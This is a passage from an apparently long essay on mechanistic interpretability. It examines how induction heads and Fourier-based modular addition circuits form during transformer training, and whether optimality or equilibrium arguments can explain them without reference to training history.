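| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key part of 3 | Copying | Smooth decline with no plateau |
| 5 and the value part of 3 | Layer 1, and matching in layer 2 | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
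| 1, 2, 5 and the value part of 3 | Matching in layer 2 | Nearly smooth decline |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches queries to keys, and the third copies the label to the output. The network learns each one fairly smoothly when the other two are in place, but the plateau returns when two or more have to develop together. Earlier work concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy. Clamping the first layer alone left a plateau, which is evidence that copying also delays the circuit's formation.

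Inserting ideal activations into each checkpoint of an ordinary run and recording the loss takes less computation, but it does not give the same information. When Singh and colleagues tried this, copying also seemed to emerge abruptly. In the two-weight network, for example, a is still only 0.07 at time 2 of ordinary training, so setting b to 1 at that checkpoint gives a loss of 0.43. If b had been 1 from the start, the loss at time 2 would be 0.009. A checkpoint shows how far a part has developed alongside the others, and a part that is easy to learn may have developed very little because its progress depended on theirs.

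Singh and colleagues had to clamp activations rather than weights because where the first layer writes its information in the residual stream appears to depend on the network's starting weights. This dependence matters to the argument from contingency. When they installed the first layer of a finished network in a new one, the new network learned much faster if both had started from the same random seed. All the networks had learned induction circuits with several previous-token heads, but a first layer from a different seed seems to compute the right information and write it where the new second layer isn't set up to read it.

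The clamping results come mostly from a single small network. Supplying the whole first layer also made the task easier by separating information that is normally mixed together in the residual stream, so the shorter plateau in that run doesn't reflect only how much the first layer had delayed the others.

### More induction heads than the task needs

In Singh and colleagues' ordinary training run, all eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. Ablating any one of them made almost no difference, except that ablating head 3 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Head 3 alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well.

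That leaves open whether the network needed several heads while it was learning. To check, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, repeating this for each head. Each network learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full network. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

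Singh and colleagues suggest that the network may be using its spare capacity to learn faster. Faster learning doesn't explain why the extra heads exist, though, because gradient descent doesn't compare fast runs with slow ones. A simpler explanation is that any head whose copying would lower the loss receives a gradient toward copying until there is little loss left to remove, so several heads develop at once. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which fits with its becoming the strongest in the full network. But head 1, the second strongest in the full network, was among the slowest on its own. Training alongside the other heads must have helped it, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the presence of head 3 was responsible.

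The connections between heads were also redundant. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and each was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The two-head account correctly describes how the circuit works, but no particular pair of heads formed as a unit.

### What the data have to be like

In the experiments described so far, the model could succeed only by copying from the context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had earlier studied a task that could be solved in two ways. They also used Omniglot, but gave each class of character the same label throughout training. A 12-layer transformer received eight labelled pictures and then one to classify. It could use the label of a similar picture among the eight (in-context learning) or the label it had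 learned in training (in-weights learning).

They tested the first ability with new characters and randomly assigned labels, and the second with familiar characters that did not occur among the eight examples. Then they varied the training data. In some training sequences, called "bursty", the character to be classified appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't find the answer just by picking the most common label. Names in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, since most are rare overall, but one that occurs in a document tends to occur several times.

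As the share of bursty sequences rose, the transformer got better at in-context learning and worse at remembering labels. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 did much the same, and burstiness wasn't enough without a large number of classes. Giving each class several possible labels also had a similar effect, as did using more varied pictures of each character. The last result surprised Chan and colleagues, because varied pictures make the whole task harder. The variety apparently hampered memorisation more than it hampered looking things up in the context.

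In all these experiments, one ability grew at the expense of the other. The two coexisted only when some classes were much more common than others, roughly in the proportions that Zipf's law describes for words. The transformer then memorised the common classes and used the context for the rest. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not learn in context when trained on the same data, even with as many parameters as the transformer.

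Singh and colleagues found that more classes delay induction heads. By clamping two subcircuits at a time, they also found that more classes slowed down matching but not copying, while more labels slowed down copying but not matching. Chan and colleagues found that more classes favour induction heads, which is compatible with the delay because the alternatives differed between the two tasks. Memorising was impossible in Singh and colleagues' task, so extra classes only made the one available solution harder to learn. In Chan and colleagues' task, extra classes made both solutions harder to learn, but had a larger effect on memorising. "A large vocabulary favours induction heads" is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it specifies the alternative.

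Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the effects of the data in a much smaller network, with two layers of one attention head each and a classifier on top. He then replaced the attention layers with an induction head that had two adjustable numbers, one for how strongly each token attends to the one before it and one for how strongly the final item attends to a matching key. This network responded to every change in the data as the two-layer network had. Reddy suggests that the network learns the in-context strategy and memorisation independently, at rates that depend on the data, until the loss is almost zero, so memorisation stops if the in-context strategy reduces the loss to that level first.

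### One step prepares the next

Reddy's network also offers a more detailed explanation of the plateau. There are L possible labels, of which N appear in the context (32 and 8 in the standard setup). Before an induction head forms, the network learns to guess among the labels in the context, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. To find out whether this matters for what follows, Reddy wrote down a simplified loss with three quantities. Let p be the strength of attention to the previous token, m the strength of matching, and c the classifier's skill at recognising a label when the attention layers pass one on. Then

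y = m·eᵖ / (eᵖ + N)

z = c·(eʸ − 1) / (eʸ + 2N) and z* = c·eʸ / (eʸ + 2N)

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z*))

The quantities are nested. Since m multiplies the term containing p, changing p has no effect while m is zero. Since c multiplies everything that depends on m, changing m has no effect while c is zero. When all three start at zero, the only one with a gradient is c, and the size of that gradient is

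(L − N) / (L(2N + 1)) = 24/544 ≈ 0.04

So c grows first, slowly, because recognising labels helps the network rule out the 24 labels that aren't in the context. Once c has grown, m has a gradient, and once m has grown, p has one too. The loss then falls steeply.

If every label appears in the context, L = N and the first gradient is also zero, because there are no absent labels to rule out. Reddy trained a simplified network on such data with six seeds. Two runs learned the in-context solution, and the other four drifted slowly into a worse one. The full network was also unreliable on such data. Singh and colleagues describe Reddy's approach as correlational. That is fair of the quantities he tracked during training, but not of this experiment, in which he removed the early stage and observed the result.

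This is a good example of a structure that depends on a simpler one coming first, as Saphra said of the complex eye. The finished network never picks at random among the labels in its input, so a description of how it works need not mention that it once did. Yet most of Reddy's runs failed without that stage. He points out that the stage may not be needed in large language models that use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, since such models may be able to recognise a copied token from the start.

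*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a related result for sequences in which each token depends directly on one earlier token, called its parent. Each token's parent is in the same position in every sequence, but the probabilities change between sequences, so the model has to estimate them from the context. The paper proves that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer makes the first layer attend from each token to its parent. The proof relies on the fact that information can only be lost as it passes along a chain, so a token shares more information with its parent than with more distant ancestors. As a result, the largest entries of the gradient correspond to the parent.

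When each token depends on the one immediately before it, the parent is the previous token, and the transformer learns an induction head. By the same reasoning, if each token depended on the token two places back, the first layer should learn to look two places back. The previous-token head therefore has its form because of a property of the data. Of the work on induction heads, this account comes closest to an equilibrium explanation, because it derives the result from the task and the learning rule without following a particular training run. The derivation requires a transformer simple enough to prove things about.

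### Why in-context learning can appear and then fade

On data that allow both strategies, a network may learn to use the context and later stop using it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in a two-layer transformer without MLPs in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Their data had 12,800 classes with fixed labels, and one of the two examples in the context always belonged to the right class.

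Swapping the two labels in the context showed which strategy the network was using. A network that copies the label from the matching example will give the swapped label, while one that relies on its memory of training will not. Early on, the network gave the swapped label almost every time. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually came to rely more on memory. By the end of training, it never gave the swapped label.

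The winning strategy relied on both memorised labels and the context. The network had learned which label goes with which class, but it used this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context, and then copied the one it chose. It did hardly better than chance when the right label was missing from the context, but could find the label when it was present, even if it was attached to the wrong picture. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

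Both strategies need second-layer heads that copy a label, and they used the same ones. When Singh and colleagues put the finished network's second layer into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved much as before, except for the ones saved before any learning was visible. The switch happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. Someone who described only the finished network would find heads that copy labels but no induction circuit, and couldn't tell that the same heads had earlier been induction heads.

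To find out why in-context learning appeared at all if the other strategy was going to replace it, Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data with random labels, where only the in-context strategy works. Its learning stalled on a long plateau. When they gave it the second layer of the finished network, it learned quickly, even though the finished network used the other strategy.

The borrowed layer might have kept something from its own earlier in-context phase. To test this, they trained another network on data that only the memory-based strategy can solve, and borrowed second layers from its checkpoints. Layers saved between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences still made in-context learning possible, while earlier and later ones did not. This is fairly strong evidence that learning the slower strategy builds a part that the faster one can use. They also found that once the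 memory-based strategy had formed completely, in-context learning did not appear even on data that allowed it. They call this relationship between the strategies "coopetition", a game theory term for rivals who also cooperate.

Their mathematical model extends the idea of parts that are useful only together. It has four vectors, of which b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer in its in-context role, and d for the first layer in its other role. With single numbers in place of vectors and all targets set to 1, the loss is

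((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The first bracket is small when the in-context strategy works, and the second factor is small when the other strategy does. Because they multiply each other, either strategy can bring the loss down. The last term, with α above zero, penalises having both a and d, as the first layer can't easily play both roles. The constant μ makes the in-context strategy slightly worse in the long run. Take μ = α = 0.1, the values Singh and colleagues used in their simulation:

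| State of the network | a, b, c, d | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context strategy complete | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 |
| Memory-based strategy complete | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

In their simulation, d was a longer vector than a (160 numbers to 20), so it took longer to learn. The in-context strategy formed first and removed most of the loss. The small loss that remained kept d growing, and d then pushed a back towards zero while b and c stayed where they were. The simulation also produced a brief setback in the slower strategy just as the faster one was forming. When Singh and colleagues went back to the transformer's loss curves, they found a similar dip that they hadn't noticed before. They say they don't fully understand it.

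Singh and colleagues also used the model to work out how to stop in-context learning from fading. In the model, if μ is zero, the faster strategy removes all the loss, so nothing then favours the slower one. In the original task, the example in the context was usually a different drawing of the character to be classified, which made matching imperfect. When they used the same drawing in both places, which left the memory-based strategy as hard as before, in-context learning persisted. The change also seemed to work in 12-layer transformers with MLPs, but that evidence is weaker because in-context learning fades so slowly in these larger models that it hadn't disappeared even without the change.

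The design can't show whether the two-layer network's final form depends on its training history. A one-layer transformer can learn the memory-based strategy, so the task doesn't require the layers to work together. But they did work together in the finished two-layer network, whose accuracy fell from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent when the second layer's keys no longer received the first layer's output. This dependence could be left over from the in-context phase, but the networks that never had such a phase also developed second layers usable for in-context learning, so it may have arisen without one.

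### From handwritten characters to language

Almost all of these experiments were possible only because someone had already described the circuit. Olsson and colleagues changed the keys as they did because they knew that an induction head needs information about the previous token. Researchers also had to know a first-layer head's ideal attention pattern before they could clamp the head to it, and which two numbers to use before they could build an induction head out of them. Chan and colleagues are the exception. They varied the data and tested behaviour, so their findings don't depend on any knowledge of a transformer's internals. But they couldn't say which parts of a network were affected by burstiness or a large number of classes, and later work on circuits identified those parts.

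It is harder to say how much of this applies to language models. The Omniglot experiments scored the network on one label at the end of each sequence, and a pretrained image network had already processed the pictures. A language model predicts every token and has to learn much besides copying, which may be why its loss shows a small bump when induction heads form rather than a plateau followed by a collapse. Still, text is bursty and its word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, both properties that Chan and colleagues found to matter. Olsson and colleagues also found that altering the keys made the change happen earlier in models trained on text, as one would expect if interacting parts cause the delay there too.

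The specific subcircuits may not carry over to other models. Olsson and colleagues report signs that some induction heads in GPT-2, an older language model, work differently. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. This requires positional information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but their models lack. An account of how previous-token heads form wouldn't explain how such a circuit forms, even though both kinds of induction head pass the same repetition test.

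Fading is the part with the least evidence from language models. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, in-context learning stayed at about the same level from the end of the window to the end of training. Those models never saw the same text twice, whereas a network trained on Omniglot sees the same characters repeatedly. Reddy, whose own networks didn't lose in-context learning either, suggests that large networks may lose it by slowly memorising a limited set of training data. If he is right, fading should be most likely in models that train on the same text many times. An experimenter could test this by training two copies of a language model for equally long, one on fresh text and one on repeated text.

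## Can the task and the optimum explain a circuit without its history?

Researchers needed checkpoints, clamped activations and networks retrained on altered data to explain how induction circuits form. That work may be unnecessary for a structure that almost any course of training would have produced. Similarly, we can explain why a marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom without knowing where on the rim it started or how often it rolled back and forth.

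### Equilibrium explanation

Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) gave this kind of account its name. The standard example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 100 males and 50 females together have 300 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 3 offspring and females 6. Parents who produce more daughters then have more grandchildren, so an inherited tendency to produce daughters spreads until the sexes are equally common. If males were rarer, the same reasoning would favour sons. The argument assumes, among other things, random mating and parents who differ in their mix of sons and daughters, but it doesn't depend on the population's starting ratio.

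Sober held that such explanations are not causal, since they don't cite the events that actually led to the outcome. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues similarly that many models in biology explain a trait as an optimum while misrepresenting the causes that produced it. *Optimality Explanations* describes a rival reading, on which these are causal explanations with the details censored. We needn't settle this to apply the idea to circuits. An equilibrium explanation of a circuit has to establish two things:

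1. The circuit is optimal under a stated criterion.
2. Training reaches such optima from a wide range of starting points.

The criterion for optimality has to be stated independently of the circuit. Otherwise Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies, because almost any structure is optimal for something.

The two-weight network y = abx shows why the second claim is needed. Of all the pairs with ab = 1, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the smallest a² + b². That is true however we train the network, but the network usually ends up near one of them only if we train it with weight decay. Even then, the criterion doesn't explain which one it approaches, because that depends on whether a + b was positive or negative at the start.

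### A circuit that adds by rotation

The best case for an equilibrium explanation is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers from 0 to 112 with p = 113. There are only 12,769 pairs, so they could train on 30 per cent of them and test on all the rest.

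The transformer places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/p for the number a. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to p. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs through identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which turns the positions of a and b into the position of a + b. Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c the score

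score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

up to a weight for each frequency. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score. Take p = 5 and the sum 3 + 4, which leaves a remainder of 2:

| Answer c | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
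| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.31. With both frequencies, the scores are 2 and −0.5, because the waves add up at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. Cancellation matters much more when p is large. For p = 113, a single frequency would score the right answer only about 0.0015 higher than the best wrong answer.

Few descriptions of a circuit have as much support as the one Nanda and colleagues gave for the transformer they analysed in most detail. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of 433 of its 512 MLP neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in activity. The score formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's outputs. Deleting every component of the output except those belonging to the five frequencies lowered the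 loss by 70 per cent, and deleting any one of the five raised it sharply.

### What the description revealed about grokking

These transformers soon got every training example right but failed on unseen pairs until about 10,000 epochs, when their accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a pattern called grokking. To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two measures applicable to any checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those five are removed.

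During the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat. The network was moving from memorised answers to the Fourier circuit, though its outputs on the training examples barely changed. It succeeded on unseen pairs only afterwards, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Nobody could have seen from the accuracy curve that the circuit had formed before accuracy jumped.

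*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents this work as evidence that interpretability can reveal how networks learn algorithms as well as how they use them. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) objects that the measures describe training at a high level without explaining the underlying optimisation. Both are right. Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit's growth only because they had first found the five frequencies in the finished network, and they acknowledge that their measures can't predict when grokking will happen. The three phases also don't explain why the network learned to add using waves rather than some other method.

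### Why waves?

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, answer that question with an optimum, the network with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Doubling all the weights would widen the gap without improving the network's method, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

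They study a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron adds

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c, where u and v hold the neuron's weights for the two inputs and w holds its weights for the outputs. Expanding the square gives a term 2u_a v_b, which is a product of the kind that the trigonometric identities need.

Any list of p weights is a sum of waves. Write û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(j) for the strength of frequency j in each of the neuron's three lists. Morwani and colleagues show that the average amount by which a neuron raises the right answer above the wrong ones is proportional to

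Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

while the size of its weights depends on the sum of the squared strengths. This makes it wasteful to spread a neuron over several frequencies. Suppose the squared strengths have to add up to 1. If they all belong to one frequency, each of its three squared strengths can be 1/3, and the product is (1/3)^1.5 ≈ 0.19. Dividing them equally between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/6)^1.5 ≈ 0.14. Each neuron therefore does best with a single frequency.

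The network does best when it uses all the frequencies, because the margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the example with p = 5, putting all the output into k = 1 gives a gap of 0.69. Splitting the same total output equally between k = 1 and k = 2 raises the gap to 1.25 without increasing the network's size, as Morwani and colleagues measure it.

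Their theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, trained on every possible pair. In any such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses one frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. They also constructed a network that gets every sum right with weights that mix many frequencies, but it has a smaller margin. The difference in margin explains why each neuron uses a single frequency instead of a mixture, which a description of the finished circuit could not explain.

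The proof shows that waves are optimal, but the evidence that training reaches the optimum is weaker. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier result that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the total loss approach the largest margin, but gradient descent might not find those weights. In the paper's experiments, the trained networks came close to the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency.

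The theorem's assumptions also differ from ordinary practice. It requires neurons that square their input and an unusual measure of size that sums the cubes of the neurons' sizes. When Morwani and colleagues used standard ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, the prediction held approximately, with each neuron's strongest frequency typically carrying about 90 per cent of its power. The theorem assumes training on every pair, which leaves no unseen examples for a network to grok.

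Other experiments suggest that the tendency to learn waves doesn't depend on fine details of training. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports similar Fourier-based algorithms and grokking in transformers whose weights can take only two or three values. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) finds Fourier features when a transformer adds four numbers instead of two, though it says we are still some way from a full theoretical understanding of how transformers do this.

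### Why those five frequencies?

For p = 113, the optimum that Morwani and colleagues describe uses all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer used five. Their theorem doesn't apply to transformers, so it neither contradicts this result nor explains it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number of frequencies depends on the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed codes for their inputs learned every frequency. Adding layers or letting the networks learn their own codes reduced the number to roughly the logarithm of p.

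They also prove that a few frequencies are enough for a comfortable margin. For p = 113, five frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.5 ahead of every wrong one. With one frequency, the lead is only 0.0015. This explains how a network can manage with five frequencies, but not why training stops there, because more frequencies would still increase the margin.

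No criterion of this kind can explain why the transformer used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 either. Suppose a copy of the network treats each number n as the original treated 2n, for both inputs and answers. The copy also adds correctly, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). It has the same weights in a different order, so its size and its margin over the whole addition table are unchanged. But its frequencies have doubled, to 28, 70, 82, 84 and 104. Frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same waves, so this is the set 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43. Multiplying by other numbers gives 54 more sets, each exactly as good as the original. The optimum therefore can't determine which of these 56 sets the network uses, and the choice must come from the random starting weights or from the random 30 per cent of pairs in the training data.

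*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies how frequencies emerge one after another during training. It describes their precise theoretical explanation as an open problem, then analyses a two-layer network of squaring neurons with p = 20. Its example inputs consist of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learns one Fourier feature, stays on a plateau, and then learns the next. The plateaus are saddles, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss could still fall. This network behaves like the two-weight network because each neuron's contribution is again a product of weights that start small.

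In that example, some frequencies are stronger than others in the inputs. Nanda and colleagues instead encoded numbers so that none resembles any other, which gives every frequency the same strength. A small advantage in the random starting weights could then determine which frequencies grow first, and explaining that outcome would require knowing the path of training.

### Why memorisation gives way

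Memorising fits the training examples as well as the Fourier circuit does, so something must favour the Fourier circuit once the training loss is nearly zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay does this. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it needs smaller weights to be equally confident in the right answers. Since weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one lowers the total loss even when every training answer is already right.

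Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A circuit that performs addition needs no change when the training set grows, whereas a memorising circuit has to store each new example. Suppose, using invented figures, that the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 100 to reach a certain confidence, and the memorising circuit needs 0.05 per example. Memorising then requires less total squared weight below 2,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues predicted that such a threshold would exist, and what should happen on either side of it, before running their experiments.

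| Prediction | Experiment, with p = 113 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More data makes memorising less efficient but leaves the general circuit unaffected | Train some networks on random labels, which they can only memorise, and others on enough data to generalise | Yes, with wide variation between seeds |
| A network that has generalised will go back to memorising if its dataset becomes small enough | Train on all pairs, then continue on a small subset | Accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero below a sharp threshold |
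| The threshold will not depend on the strength of weight decay | Repeat with several strengths | The curves almost coincided |
| Close to the threshold, some networks may generalise only partly | 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples | At least 6 clear cases, including one with 83 per cent accuracy |

Varma and colleagues call the second effect ungrokking and the fourth semi-grokking. Their theory didn't strictly imply semi-grokking, since it also allowed one circuit to dominate completely. They also suspect that many of the partial cases would have generalised fully with longer training. Ungrokking is the more impressive result. It resembles the part of Fisher's argument in which the sex ratio returns to equality from either side. A network that already has the general circuit still loses it when memorising becomes more efficient, so learning that circuit first doesn't make it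 permanent.

The theory explains which kind of circuit training favors, but it doesn't explain the delay in grokking, because an optimum doesn't specify when training will reach it. To explain the delay, Varma and colleagues also assume that networks learn the general circuit more slowly. They built a small simulation with two ready-made circuits and found that the delay disappeared when both were learned at the same speed. They leave open why real networks learn the general circuit more slowly and why grokking takes so much longer on smaller datasets.

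Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, argues that watching mechanisms form could let developers intervene before an unwanted capability is complete. Knowing only that a network with enough data will eventually generalise would not help them much in deciding when to intervene.

Varma and colleagues' explanation also relies on weight decay, but other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. This is plausible, but it would weaken the explanation unless that tendency could be identified independently of the cases it is meant to explain. The variation between seeds is another limit, because runs with the same data and weight decay should end up about equally efficient if training always reached the most efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues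 speculate that each run finds a different version of the general circuit, perhaps with different frequencies, and that the starting weights determine which.

### The clock and the pizza

An equilibrium explanation is weaker if the same task leads to different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with p = 59 and found two algorithms, both of which start by placing numbers on a circle. One is the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying one input by the other, and attention can do this.

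The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For frequency k, this point is

cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

The pair in the second bracket gives a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which thin slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. This requires absolute values but no multiplication of inputs, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The score becomes

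|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is a weakness because when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre and contains no information about the sum. With p = 5, the sums 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both have the answer 2. A clock with k = 1 gives that answer a score of 1 for both, but a pizza with k = 1 gives it 0.81 for the first and only 0.31 for the second. With k = 2 the pizza's two scores are reversed, so a pizza network can use several circles to compensate for pairs that score low on one circle.

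When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in a network whose attention was fixed and uniform, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. They then mixed uniform and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly uniform attention learned pizzas, and those with mostly learned attention learned clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn clocks.

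Since the boundary depends on the architecture, an equilibrium explanation might still work if it takes the architecture as given. A one-layer transformer's lack of an induction circuit can be explained this way, without any history. Zhong and colleagues outline such an explanation, suggesting that the network uses whichever of its parts is better at the job. But they offer no criterion under which the clock is optimal on one side of the boundary and the pizza on the other, and they found networks that seemed to combine the two.

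Some of the pizza network's structure also looks like a product of its training history. Each of its three main circles had a companion, on which pairs from opposite sides of the main circle were close together. The main circles alone achieved 99.7 per cent accuracy and the companions alone 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early to make up for the main circles' weakness on these pairs, and that weight decay later made them nearly redundant. The companions would then be largely vestigial, although the network still needs all six circles to get every answer right. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the conjecture on earlier checkpoints, which would easily show whether accuracy had once depended more on the companions.

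Networks can also learn algorithms other than the clock and the pizza. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34 per cent passed a strict test for circular codes. Among those with two to four layers, 6 to 12 per cent did. Some of the others had codes that lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study, so the well-understood algorithms described only a minority of their successful networks.

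### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues believe this variety is superficial. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

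A neuron can do something similar for a prime such as 67, which has no smaller factors to use in this way. With frequency 11, adding 6 to a number moves it almost exactly once round the circle, since 11 × 6 = 66. The neuron therefore responds in nearly the same way to 0, 6 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and combining neurons with several frequencies leaves a single number. Clocks and pizzas are then two ways to carry out this plan, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

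They support this with clocks, pizzas and conventional networks of one to four layers, using many seeds and both prime and composite values of p. In all these designs most neurons responded in simple waves, and relabelling the numbers to give every neuron a frequency of 1 made neurons from different designs look alike. But their proofs assume that neurons respond in waves, so the unified description doesn't explain why networks learn waves without an argument like that of Morwani and colleagues.

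I don't think the two papers conflict, because they describe the networks at different levels, and a more abstract description will always fit more networks. The differences it leaves out affect how the networks fail. A pizza that loses some of its circles fails on pairs that are nearly opposite, while a damaged clock has no such weakness. So the task may explain why networks combine approximate cosets, but the balance between attention and the other layers explains why a particular network does so with a pizza. McCracken and colleagues also note that training occasionally produces a network with a single frequency, which has a very poor margin, so even at the abstract level training doesn't always reach a good optimum.

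### Counting the solutions

Modular addition is unusual because researchers can write down its best solutions. For other tasks, they could instead ask what proportion of possible weight settings give each kind of solution. If nearly all low-loss settings behave alike, it may not matter how training found them.

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes this idea precise. Take a point where the loss is at a minimum, and consider the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume they occupy shrinks roughly in proportion to

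ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby weights do almost as well. For the two-weight network, the loss is within ε of zero in a band along the curve ab = 1, and the band's width is proportional to √ε. So λ is ½. If there were only one isolated minimum, the low-loss region would be a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the band by a factor of 10 but the disc by a factor of 100.

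The theory was made for Bayesian statistics, in which one weighs all possible weights by how well they fit the data. With n examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is its average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.02 but a λ that is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the better fit is worth 20 and the extra complexity costs 69, so the simpler solution wins. With 5,000 examples the figures are 100 and 85, and the more accurate solution wins. This gives a reason for networks to change from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate, without mentioning the steps in between.

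But gradient descent moves from one setting of the weights to a nearby one without covering all of them, so it may not reach a region even if that region is large. Applying the theory to training therefore assumes the second claim of an equilibrium explanation without establishing it. Even when that assumption holds, the coefficient can't explain why the two-weight network ended at (2.06, 0.49) and not (1.06, 0.94), because it is ½ at every point on the curve ab = 1.

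Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea without using gradient descent. They sampled weights at random, looked at networks that happened to have a low loss on the training data, and found that these can generalise too. This is good evidence that generalisation doesn't always depend on the path of training, because these networks were never trained. Most ways to fit the data within that architecture may generalise well.

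Random sampling is practical only for small datasets. A network that guesses between two classes gets 20 examples all right about once in a million attempts. For the roughly 3,800 training pairs that Nanda and colleagues used, with 113 possible answers each, sampling would in practice never succeed. Good performance on unseen data also doesn't imply a particular circuit, since networks can do modular addition well with either the clock or the pizza algorithm. To explain a circuit this way, someone would have to inspect the sampled networks and find the same circuit in most of them.

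### Do different networks converge?

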